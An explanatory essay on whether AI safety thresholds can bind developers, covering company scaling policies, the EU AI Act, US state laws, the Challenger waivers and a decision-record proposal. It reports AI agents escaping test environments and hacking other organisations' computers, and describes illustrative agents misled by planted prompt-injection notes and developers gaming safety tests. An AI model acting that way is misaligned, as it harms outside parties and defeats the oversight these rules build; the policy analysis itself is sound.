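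Anthropic's reason is that the danger to the public depends on what all developers do. If a careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace of development, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened, but considered it likely enough to prepare for.

In the formula for stopping a release, this argument lowers e, the share of the loss that stopping prevents. The earlier example assumed that stopping prevented the whole loss, which gave a critical probability of 2 percent. If rivals would soon release something just as dangerous, stopping might prevent only a tenth of the loss, which raises the critical probability to 20 percent. This reasoning is sound for one company, but if every company follows it, they all release models that none of them would have released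 alone. Each company also estimates e itself, and a low estimate allows it to go ahead with the release.

Anthropic has a partial safeguard for cases where a comparison with rivals plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report, and Anthropic must publish an analysis of its competitors and of the benefits of continuing.

The last row of the table shows the bigger weakness. Anthropic accepts that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in and will have to use its best judgement. If the evidence about rivals is missing, the promise to delay does not apply. Under FedRAMP's default for cloud providers, missing evidence instead leaves the stricter duty in place.

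Critics see the change as a retreat. Zvi's blog post *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin, including that the new policy abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop when the company cannot give enough assurance about risk. In an online discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one participant argued that the old promise read as unconditional, and that if it had always depended on rivals making similar promises, the policy could have said so. Anthropic replies that it always meant the policy to be a living document. Both can be right, because the old policy stated clearly when the company would pause but also left the company free to change the text.

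OpenAI had taken a similar position earlier. Its April 2025 framework allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

### Can a company bind itself?

The first year of Anthropic's policy shows how a company can resolve a breach of its own rule by changing the rule. The policy required evaluations every three months, and Anthropic reported in October 2024 that it had finished one set three days late. The next version allowed six months. The original policy also required a sixfold margin (a guard band) between the models tested and the dangerous level, but the tests in one field had not been designed to establish it. The next version dropped the fixed margin. Anthropic gave reasonable grounds for both changes, saying that short deadlines led to rushed tests and that the science could not support a precise margin. But a factory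 that missed a legal deadline for noise monitoring could not extend the deadline itself.

Being able to revise a policy is useful when thresholds are new. Anthropic's 2023 policy required stronger safeguards if a model could replicate and survive autonomously. A year later the company decided that this ability, at the level it had first considered, did not justify those safeguards, and turned the threshold into a checkpoint that prompts more testing. A statute with the same error might have forced developers to spend money on the wrong danger for years. This is Kaplow's argument for waiting when a situation is rare or changes each time, and it is probably the best defence of these policies.

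Publishing reasons makes it harder for a developer to abuse its freedom to revise its policy. Anthropic records every change in a public log, and its risk reports set out arguments that outsiders can examine. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) claims that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is "very unlikely". It supports this with four weaker claims, which describe such misalignment, or something close to it, as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together these can justify the stronger claim if they are independent, since four reasons that each halve the odds cut them to a sixteenth. If all four rest on the same mistaken assumption, they may not reduce the odds at all. Readers can contest an argument like this in ways they cannot contest a bare announcement that a model is safe. But no single result would prove the argument wrong, so it works poorly as a trigger.

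Outside evaluators can contest a developer's risk assessment to some extent. Anthropic's policy says a reviewer must have no financial interest in the company and may publish any criticism that doesn't reveal confidential information. These terms are better than those for METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, when OpenAI's staff had to approve the text. According to Zvi, METR questioned the methods of an Anthropic risk report but agreed that the risk was low. However, nobody outside the company can block a release, and the yearly external compliance review covers only whether Anthropic followed its procedures.

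Reputation is the remaining restraint, and it works only if people notice. Anthropic gives at least 200 employees the full risk reports, lets staff report breaches anonymously and promises not to use contracts to stop them raising safety concerns in public. It also publicly grades itself on goals it describes as "not hard commitments". Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026, almost three months early, the company met one of these goals, which was to find weaknesses in its filters for weapons-related requests at least as well as the participants in its reward programme. When Calvin published his complaints, Amodei replied at length, which suggests that the criticism had some force. His reply listed costly decisions, such as delaying an earlier model.

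Those costs are the best evidence that the companies take their policies seriously, but they don't show that the policies bind. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic's delay to January were among the most expensive decisions of 2026, and neither clearly followed from a written threshold. When Astra did cross one, OpenAI added safeguards and released the model within days of designating it Critical. A convincing test would be a case in which management wanted to go ahead, the policy prohibited it, and management complied without first changing the policy. None of the decisions described here is clearly such a case, though one could have happened in private.

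OpenAI has since proposed thresholds that all leading developers would share. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* reports that each developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing the next threshold, so that cautious companies would not lose business to careless ones. Developers would first have to show that they can monitor a model's behaviour well enough. OpenAI suggests measuring progress with a combination of perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text, and other tests. It accepts that this measure does not show whether a model is controllable.

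Shared thresholds would address Anthropic's concern about pausing alone only if each company could trust the others' results. A developer that reported its own model's perplexity on text it chose could stay below a threshold indefinitely. The companies would need a common test and an outside party to run it.

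## Giving thresholds and prohibitions the force of law

Most AI laws in Europe and the United States use a measurement to decide which companies have duties at all, ban a practice outright, or require a company to write its own safety policy and follow it. These approaches are easier than ordering developers to use a common test and have an outsider run it.

| What the law does | Trigger | Duty | Enforcer | Maximum penalty |
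|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifies a model (EU AI Act, Article 51) | More than 10^25 operations in training, or a decision by the European Commission | Test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents, keep it secure | The Commission's AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Prohibits a practice (EU AI Act, Article 5) | A practice on the list | Do not sell or use the system for it | National authorities and the AI Office | 7% of worldwide turnover or €35 million, whichever is higher |
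| Makes the user stop (US memorandum M-25-21) | A federal agency uses high-impact AI without the minimum practices | Stop using it, unless the agency grants a waiver | The agency, overseen by the White House budget office | No fine |
| Makes the developer publish and follow a policy (California's SB 53) | More than 10^26 operations in training and annual revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework and comply with it | The state's attorney general | $1 million per violation |
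| The same (New York's RAISE Act, as amended) | Much the same as California's | Much the same as California's | The state's attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

None of the five sets a test score above which a developer may not release a model.

### Classifying models by computing power

The European Union's AI Act covers AI systems and the general-purpose models inside them, such as the language models behind chatbots. Its heaviest duties for models apply to those with "systemic risk", roughly the potential to cause large-scale harm. Under *Article 51*, as published online by the European Commission, a model belongs in this class if it has "high impact capabilities", judged with suitable tools and benchmarks, or if the Commission, the EU's executive, decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

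Judging the capabilities of every new model would be slow, so the Act adds a shortcut. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. Developers often estimate the total for a language model with a simple formula:

- training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers that make up the model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold. Training the same model on 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^25 operations, which is over the threshold.

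The next article, reproduced in the law firm Hannes Snellman's *Art. 52 AI Act*, requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will. The law firm Pinsent Masons points out that the Act expects providers to know in advance, because they have to allocate computing power before training starts. A capability test can't give this much warning because it can't be run until the model is at least partly trained.

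To contest the classification, a provider must argue that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk despite crossing the threshold. Pinsent Masons treats this as a narrow ground. Under the Commission's guidelines, the argument must rest on what the model can do, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). For example, a developer whose expensive training run produced a mediocre model could submit its poor benchmark results. The Commission then accepts or rejects the argument.

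The Act has remedies for both false alarms and misses. The provider must prove that a wrongly flagged model is harmless, while the Commission must find and designate a missed one, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. Misses are a real possibility because models below the state of the art may pose systemic risks through their reach, scalability or scaffolding (the software and tools around a model), as the European Commission accepts in its questions and answers, *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024).

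Computing power is easy to measure because it is a single number, an inspector can compare it with the data centre's records, and the model's behaviour cannot change it. But it measures the input to training rather than the capabilities of the resulting model. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, as in Anthropic's example, a developer could match today's 10^25-operation model in two years with about 1.1 × 10^24 operations, far below the threshold.

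The Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, citing better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons. It doesn't specify whether the threshold should go up or down. It should rise as computing gets cheaper if the aim is to cover only the most advanced models, but fall as methods improve if the aim is to cover every model above a fixed level of danger.

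A provider whose model crosses the threshold has four extra duties, which Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) summarises. The provider must evaluate the model, including by deliberately attacking it; assess and reduce systemic risks; document and report serious incidents; and protect the model and its hardware from cyberattack. Publishing the model under an open licence does not remove these duties.

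### How the Code of Practice sets a limit

The Act requires providers to reduce systemic risk but does not define how much risk is acceptable. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the EU published in July 2025, leaves that decision to the companies. Signing is voluntary, and following the Code is one way to show compliance with the Act. Arab48 lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories.

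The Code's chapter on safety and security applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. In outline, a signatory has to:

1. Identify the systemic risks its model could pose.
2. Define measurable tiers for each risk, mainly in terms of what the model can do, with at least one tier that the model has not yet reached.
3. Explain how it will use the tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable, and include a safety margin for uncertainty.
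4. Test the model and compare the results with these criteria.
5. Go ahead with development, release or use only if the risks are acceptable. If they are not, it must add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it, and then assess the risks again.

This is an if-then commitment much like those in the companies' own policies, except that a regulator receives the document and can ask about it. The safety margin is a guard band. On its face, the fifth step is also stricter than Anthropic's current policy, because it applies regardless of what competitors do.

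But each company still decides what "acceptable" means, and one that sets its risk tiers high will rarely have to stop. The Commission can argue that lenient criteria fail to meet the Act's duty to reduce systemic risk, but it would then have to decide how much risk is tolerable, which the Act does not specify.

### Article 5: practices that no score can excuse

*Article 5* bans certain practices whatever a test finds, but some of its bans are much easier to apply than others. One covers AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The same software could therefore be legal in a clinic but illegal in an office, and an inspector mostly needs to know where it runs and why. Another ban, quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, covers manipulative techniques that materially distort people's behaviour and cause,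 or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. To apply it, the inspector needs evidence about the effects on people, which experts may well interpret differently.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 amendment, added two bans that took effect on 2 December. One covers realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activities, without the person's explicit consent. The other covers child sexual abuse material. According to UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, relaying a Politico report, the ban on sexualised fakes followed an outcry over xAI's chatbot Grok, which had briefly let users make such images of real people.

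A law against every system that can produce such pictures would cover most image generators. The amendment instead makes the provider's liability depend on the system's purpose and safeguards. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, quotes the conditions, which work out like this:

| Is the forbidden material the system's purpose? | Is it a foreseeable and reproducible result, without significant technical modification? | Are there reasonable and adequate safeguards? | May the provider offer the system? |
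|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Any answer | Any answer | No |
| No | No | Any answer | Yes |
| No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | No |

The last two rows can describe the same model, which the provider may sell only with a working filter. The law therefore forbids a particular configuration of the model. The provider can comply by retraining the model so that it no longer produces such images, or by keeping the ability and adding safeguards.

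A company or person using an AI system breaks the ban only if their purpose is to make the forbidden material. A design studio that uses a poorly protected image generator for furniture catalogues therefore does not break the ban, even though the generator's provider does.

Deciding whether safeguards are adequate takes judgement. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law, lists examples such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse. Under the preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the forbidden output, but it specifies no acceptable failure rate. Suppose 2,000 people a day try to make a forbidden image and the filter stops 99.5 percent of them. Ten still succeed every day, and the text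 does not settle whether that is a sufficient reduction.

Because adequacy is tied to the state of the art, a provider can also fall out of compliance without changing anything. A filter that is among the best in 2026 may be well below standard by 2028. This is useful against a provider that installs one filter and never updates it, but it makes the duty hard to predict. The Commission has published draft guidelines on the ban and is accepting comments until 8 January 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

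The ban is also harder to apply to published models, because anyone who downloads one can try to remove its safeguards. It covers results that people can get "without requiring significant technical modification", so its reach depends heavily on whether deleting a few lines of filter code counts as significant. The preamble says only that corrective measures should be reasonable for how the provider released the system, and mentions open-source releases as an example.

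Testing compliance could involve making illegal material, so the preamble accepts legitimate safety testing where national law allows a defence for it. A drafter who makes a duty depend on safeguards should check for this kind of conflict, because a provider that is not allowed to test its filter can't show that it works.

### Federal agencies: meet the minimum or stop

The US government's rule for its own agencies applies to particular uses of AI, regardless of how much computing power went into the model. The White House's Office of Management and Budget issued the rule as memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025. Under the memorandum, AI is "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as people's rights, benefits or safety. A system that recommends whether to refuse a disability claim would normally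 count, while one that drafts press releases would not.

The memorandum gave agencies a year to put minimum practices in place for these high-impact uses. They had to test each system before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it and train the staff who worked with it. They also had to ensure that a person could intervene, give people affected by a decision a way to appeal, and seek feedback from users. If a use did not meet the minimum practices, the agency had to stop it safely.

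The memorandum requires an agency to stop using a system if the agency has skipped a required practice, even if the system works well. An agency that has never tested its benefits system must stop using it. If the agency runs the test and finds that the system wrongly flags 8 percent of honest claims, it has met the testing requirement, and officials must decide whether that rate is tolerable because the memorandum sets no limit. Breaches are easy to detect, since an impact assessment either exists or doesn't, but an agency can satisfy much of the rule with documents that change nothing, like the hospital board that notes a safety evaluation in its minutes.

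If an agency cannot comply, its chief AI officer may also waive a practice for a particular use instead of stopping that use. The officer must determine in writing that the practice would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must also track waivers and report them to the budget office, and the agency must publish a summary. These precautions are sensible, but the officer works for the agency that wants to keep the system. In the nuclear industry, by contrast, the regulator sets the limits within which a plant can extend a deadline.

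### California and New York: publish a policy and follow it

California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, lets an outsider enforce a developer's internal policy. It covers "frontier" models, which are trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold. Its main duties apply to developers that, together with their affiliated companies, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

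A large developer must write, publish and comply with a framework that explains how it handles catastrophic risks. The framework must include the thresholds the developer uses to judge whether a model could pose such a risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk, roughly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving dangers such as help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or a model that evades its developer's control.

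The law leaves developers to set their own thresholds. If a developer's framework says that a model above a certain level will stay unreleased until it has stronger safeguards, releasing the model without them is a violation. If the framework says only that the developer will "consider" safeguards, the attorney general has little to enforce. This gives developers an unfortunate incentive to make vague promises, which carry less legal risk than exact ones.

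The developer can also change the framework, but it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days of a material change. A company could therefore legally delete a promise to pause, provided it met this requirement and followed the new version. SB 53 does stop a company from quietly ignoring its own policy, which a purely internal rule cannot do.

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if this would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, from causes such as weapons of mass destruction. The governor signed the bill in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. The amended text replaces the prohibition with a duty, modelled on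 California's, to publish a framework and follow it.

| | SB 53 | RAISE as first passed | RAISE as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on deployment | None | If it would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm | None |
| Safety policy | Publish it and comply with it | Publish it and implement it | Publish it and comply with it |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 72 hours |
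| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The deleted clause was a standard in Kaplow's sense, because a court would have decided afterwards which risks were unreasonable. Developers would have been unsure what the clause allowed, especially since no court has ruled on a reasonable level of risk for such a model. But the clause would also have applied to developers whose own frameworks were lenient. Under the amended version, a developer that follows a lenient framework can release a dangerous model without violating the duty to follow it.

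The American fines are small compared with what a company can lose by stopping a release. In the invented example of the 100 systems, stopping a release cost $2 million, so a company that cared only about money would rather pay a $1 million fine. For a leading developer, a delay can cost far more. The European maximum, 3 percent of turnover, would be €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion. The American laws may still have more effect than their fines alone would, because legal proceedings also damage a company's reputation.

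### Enforcement by December 2026

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. On 29 August it used its new powers for the first time, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. It sent one set of information requests about safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring, but did not name the recipients. It sent a second set to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Arab48 says the requests to these companies were about safety, but Mondaq's account is more detailed and probably right.

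When the Commission requests information, the provider must hand over documents, and the Commission can fine it for incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are not enough, the Commission can evaluate the model itself. The Act also lets the Commission require a provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. European law therefore lets officials decide to stop a release, but no measurement triggers that power automatically.

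The first serious test concerns OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents broke into other organisations' computers during safety tests in the summer. Both companies told the Commission before they told the public, according to The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026) reports that the Commission later sent each company two requests for information and received the replies on 24 November. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who expected formal proceedings that month or in January. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the replies. The Commission has not fined either company.

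The Act may not apply. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute its scope. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but it does cover "testing in real world conditions", according to the clause reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It is unclear whether that covers an agent that escapes onto the internet, because the agent is in real-world conditions but nobody planned to test it there.

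A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* made a different argument. The official said the Commission will not apply the rules during the test phase, but they become applicable if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. This makes practical sense, because an attack harms people whether or not the model is on sale, but it isn't in the clause. The Commission would have a stronger argument under the Act's duty to assess systemic risks that may come from a model's development as well as its use. It would also have a simpler case if any of the models involved was already on sale, since the exclusion covers only activity before release.

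The dispute arises because the drafters tied most duties to the moment a model goes on the market, but a sufficiently capable agent can do damage before then. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework avoids this problem at its Critical level by requiring safeguards during development.

The ban on intimate images has a clear trigger, but enforcement has so far been weak. Nine of the EU's ten most popular sites for digitally undressing people were still accessible on the day the ban began, according to a count by the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation, reported by UA.News. The first day is too early to judge the ban, but these sites are the easiest cases in law, because their purpose is to produce the forbidden images and nobody needs to assess their safeguards. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed authorities to enforce the Act, and eleven other countries had made only temporary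 appointments.

The fines may also be too low for the worst offenders. For a small company, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts, according to Jarovsky, so a site with a turnover of €2 million would risk at most €140,000, not €35 million. The Commission is also pressing the companies that help people find such sites. On the first day of the ban, it used a separate law on online platforms to ask Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing about these apps, The Brussels Times reports.

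The Act's largest set of duties, which covers "high-risk" systems, has not taken effect. The Act classifies systems as high-risk mainly by their use, for example in hiring, education or border control, and requires providers to manage the risks and keep records. The 2026 amendment delayed these rules until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as lifts and toys, according to 1848's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation*, a copy of the EU's announcement.

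The European Union blames the delay partly on late technical standards, which are meant to tell providers how to comply. Paul Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* explains that lawmakers considered starting the duties only when the standards were ready but settled on fixed dates. Fixed dates give companies certainty and stop anyone from postponing the law by writing standards slowly. But if the standards are late again, companies will have to comply without them, or the EU will have to move the dates a second time.

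In the United States, SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

### Should a statute set a capability threshold?

Under a statutory threshold, a developer could no longer rewrite its own limits as Anthropic did with its testing interval and its promise to pause. A statute would also require every developer in a market to stop at the same point, which would greatly weaken Anthropic's argument against pausing alone. The argument would still have some force, because developers outside the law's reach could continue.

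The main argument against giving thresholds the force of law is that few capability tests are good enough. The choice of harness greatly changed GPT-6 Astra's score, and the treatment of cheating greatly changed GPT-5.6 Sol's. A statute could specify both, but it would soon be out of date. SWE-bench Verified lasted about 18 months, and the EU has taken much longer than that just to produce standards for high-risk systems.

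A legal threshold also changes how developers test. A company has some reason to find out everything its model can do, because customers pay for ability. If a high score meant a ban, the company would have a reason to test less thoroughly. It might give the model fewer attempts or weaker tools, and an outsider would struggle to prove that this was deliberate. A compute threshold is harder to evade this way, because a developer that trains with less computing power usually gets a weaker model.

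A capability threshold also ignores behaviour, which was OpenAI's reason for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra.

These objections are strong against a law that writes a test and a pass mark into the statute and bans every model above that mark, but weaker against one that sets the duty and lets a regulator choose and update the test. The AI Act already allows this second approach. Its basic criterion is capability, judged with benchmarks and other tools, and the Commission may add benchmarks on its own. Although the compute figure is the only number in the article, it is just a presumption.

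The duty should also fit the quality of the test. A doubtful result is enough to require a notification or an independent evaluation, since a false alarm would waste only some weeks of work. Forbidding a release should require better evidence, such as the model repeatedly completing the whole dangerous task under conditions that an outsider controls. The law also needs a default for when a test proves faulty. If the regulator withdraws a benchmark, developers of models above the compute threshold could still be required to submit to outside evaluation until there is a replacement.

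## Handling exceptions, enforcement and revision

A binding rule can become advice again, with no change to its wording, if the people it restrains can exempt themselves and do so every time. NASA imposed a formal constraint on space shuttle launches in July 1985, then waived it for every launch up to that of Challenger, which broke apart in January 1986 and killed its crew of seven.

### The Challenger launch constraint

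Each joint in the shuttle's booster rockets had a primary rubber O-ring and a backup to keep hot gas in. In June 1985 the contractor, Morton Thiokol, took apart a nozzle joint that had flown in April. The primary ring had never sealed, and hot gas had eroded it by 0.171 inches. The backup had held, but it was eroded too. Thiokol had calculated a maximum possible erosion of 0.090 inches, using a model that assumed the primary ring would seal.

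Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, placed a launch constraint on the next flight and all later ones. Under a 1980 Marshall letter, a serious open problem remained a constraint until somebody resolved it or had "sufficient rationale" to conclude that it would not occur on the flight, so the definition itself included an exception for unresolved problems.

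The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident counted six consecutive waivers before Challenger's last flight, and Mulloy testified that he had waived the constraint for that flight too. He had imposed the constraint, and he also decided whether to lift it. A handwritten note on the problem record, discussed in the Commission's hearings, read "constraint can be lifted by project manager."

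Three senior officials did not know about the constraint or the waivers: Jesse Moore, the head of space flight at NASA headquarters; Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager; and Gene Thomas, the launch director. NASA's rules required Marshall to report launch constraints to Aldrich's level. Mulloy testified that everyone knew about the O-ring concerns, but the Commission found no mention of them in several inches of paper from Challenger's readiness reviews. Thiokol's witnesses said they had not known of the constraint either, although the company's letters cited the number of the record that contained it.

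The constraint covered only the nozzle joint, but on Challenger, gas escaped through a field joint, which connects two of the booster's main segments. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, suggested to Mulloy that if the analysis of the nozzle joint had been wrong, the similar analysis of the field joint was suspect too. Actually halting launches would have kept Challenger on the ground, but NASA could have satisfied the constraint by repairing only the nozzle joint.

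### Misconduct or mistake?

The Commission concluded that the waivers appeared to have compromised flight safety, and that no system required all levels of management to consider them. It also criticised Marshall for tending to handle serious problems internally. According to the Commission, NASA and Thiokol accepted more damage as the damage grew.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan (2004), in *Theorizing disaster*, disagrees about what kind of failure this was. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, she was looking for a case of organisational misconduct and thought she had found one, but changed her mind after reading NASA's records. The Commission had taken "waive" to mean "ignore", but at NASA a waiver was a signed document that allowed an exception after an engineering review. A launch constraint guaranteed that extra review but did not halt flights.

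Vaughan calls the wider pattern the normalisation of deviance. Engineers found damage, treated it as a possible sign of danger, analysed it and reclassified it as an acceptable risk. When the next flight came back safely, that decision became a precedent for accepting more damage. The engineers who later opposed Challenger's launch had prepared the earlier risk assessments. Senior managers saw little of the detail, because by the final review thick packages of charts and day-long arguments had shrunk to two pages and ten minutes.

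Mulloy's testimony supports Vaughan on the meaning of "constraint". He told the Commission's chairman that a constraint meant presenting the data at the readiness review. It therefore required a review, though its name suggested a prohibition, and the project manager decided what followed. Even if every waiver was in order, Marshall failed to report the constraint to Aldrich's level.

The disagreement matters for anyone designing a rule, because penalties might have deterred managers who knew they were breaking one but would not have deterred managers who believed they were following it. For the second group, NASA needed a different procedure.

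A run of safe flights was also much weaker evidence than it seemed. After n successes and no failures, the highest failure rate that still fits the record, at 95 percent confidence, is

- 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For six flights this is 39 percent, and for all 24 shuttle flights before Challenger's last it is about 12 percent. The formula assumes that every flight faces the same conditions, but Challenger's last launch was in much colder weather than any earlier shuttle launch.

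### Designing a waiver

The 1985 waivers had some features of a good waiver. They were written, they gave reasons, and each covered a single flight. The table compares them with a hypothetical waiver for an email agent. The agent has failed its prompt injection test, so a binding rule stops it from sending email outside the company.

| Part of the waiver | Shuttle boosters, 1985 | Invented waiver for an email agent |
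|---|---|---|
| Who approves it | The manager of the booster project | An official at the regulator |
| Reason | Engineers expected any damage to stay within past experience | Customers need confirmations for trips they have already booked |
| Compensating measure | A leak test at higher pressure | The agent may send only a fixed form, to the address on the booking |
| Expiry | After one flight | After 14 days, or sooner if the model or its tools change |
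| Who must know | Three senior officials did not | The company's chief executive and the regulator |
| Limit on repeats | None | A second waiver within six months triggers a review of the rule |

The approver should be someone who is not responsible for the project's schedule. According to NASA's *Implementation of the Recommendations*, the director of the whole shuttle programme took over the power to set, remove and waive launch constraints after the accident. Safety staff could also propose constraints, and every flight readiness review had to cover them. This took the decision away from the booster project but kept it inside the programme, with a director who was also responsible for the budget.

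After NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) recommended an independent engineering authority responsible for technical requirements and all waivers to them. The journalist Graham Warwick quoted a board member, Stephen Turcotte: "The programme should not be deciding its own margins."

An approver needs data, time and enough expertise to refuse, as well as independence. The Presidential Commission reported that nobody invited safety staff to the teleconference about the cold, held the night before Challenger's launch. The Columbia board found that safety staff in the Columbia era often accepted critical risks without qualitative or quantitative support. The American rule on critically undercapitalised banks comes closer to a good design, because a regulator needs a second agency's agreement to delay closing one.

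A compensating measure needs its own test, because it can make the problem worse. Marshall justified flying partly by checking the nozzle joint for leaks at 200 pounds per square inch instead of 100, to confirm that the primary ring could seal. But the pressurised air also blew holes in the protective putty, and the holes let jets of hot gas reach the rings. Nozzle O-ring problems occurred on 12 percent of flights when the test used 50 pounds, 56 percent at 100 pounds and 88 percent at 200 pounds. Thiokol and NASA witnesses told the Commission they had known that the higher pressure could contribute to erosion.

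An expiry date forces a new decision, but each shuttle waiver lasted only one flight and Mulloy kept issuing new ones, so the count matters too. If the third waiver had sent the constraint to an outside reviewer, the review would have begun with three more flights to go before Challenger's. The count should cover the launches or systems that have used the exception, because a project could otherwise avoid the limit with one very broad waiver.

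### Keeping permission separate from evidence

People can also come to treat permission to go ahead as evidence that a system is safe. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, proposes a method for recording decisions about AI systems that keeps the two apart. The name stands for Risk-Based Evaluability Design. Each claim about a system, such as "it never pays a refund above its limit", has one of four statuses: supported, refuted, unresolved or not applicable. A separate record holds the decision, of which there are five kinds:

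| Decision | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Deploy | Operation within stated limits |
| Restrict | Operation only under narrower conditions, such as fewer users or a shorter period |
| Escalate | Nothing new until a higher authority decides |
| Remediate | No wider use until someone fixes the fault and tests the system again |
| Stop | Nothing, because the organisation withdraws the system or the function |

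Eight rules govern the first two decisions. For example, an organisation may not deploy a system while the evidence refutes an important claim about it. Any exception to the rules needs a reason, an approver and an expiry date, and it does not change the status of any claim. Under these rules, the claim that the Space Shuttle's primary O-ring sealed its joint would have become "refuted" in June 1985. It would have kept that status through every waiver until new evidence changed it, so anyone reading the paperwork would have seen "refuted" as well as "acceptable".

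Srivastava illustrates the method with an invented customer service agent that can issue refunds. In 3 of 20 tests, a planted note made the agent attempt a refund above its limit. None of 25 forced attempts at such a refund succeeded, but that result was still consistent with a failure rate of up to 13.7 percent. The maximum acceptable rate had been set at 10 percent beforehand, so the claim stayed unresolved. The company then added a separate payment control, and none of 60 further attempts succeeded, which lowered the upper bound on the failure rate to 6 percent.

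The decision was still only to restrict the agent to 5 percent of customer requests for 30 days, because nobody yet had realistic evidence on the flat ban on unauthorised refunds. Srivastava points out that the 5 percent cap limits only the scale of the harm. When a serious claim is refuted or unresolved, a restriction must also name a tested control that stops the harm from reaching people. This is also a good standard for the compensating measures in a waiver.

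R-BED is a proposal by an independent researcher, and no one has tested it on a real system. The numbers in the refund example are made up. A published script reproduces the arithmetic, which shows that the rules give definite answers but not that the answers are good. Srivastava lists seven hypotheses for others to test, including that the rules block decisions experts consider unsupported without blocking many that experts would support. None of the eight rules counts exceptions, so an organisation could apparently keep renewing one, as Mulloy did.

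### When a duty spoils the measurement

A rule can also become ineffective when no waivers are granted, if people learn to improve the score without reducing the danger. Economists call this Goodhart's law. Once a bad score triggers an expensive duty, the cheapest way to avoid a bad score may be to train the system on the test instead of making it safer.

In the invented example of the 100 systems, the test caught 90 percent of the 5 dangerous ones, and an unflagged system had about a 0.6 percent chance of being dangerous. Suppose developers learn to get half of the dangerous systems it caught past the test, without making them safer. The test now flags 2.25 dangerous systems on average and misses 2.75. An unflagged system now has about a 3 percent chance of being dangerous, which is above the critical probability of 2 percent. Releasing everything that passes would cost $289 million on average,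 compared with $200 million for stopping every system. The test no longer justifies releasing a system that passes, although its questions and pass mark are the same.

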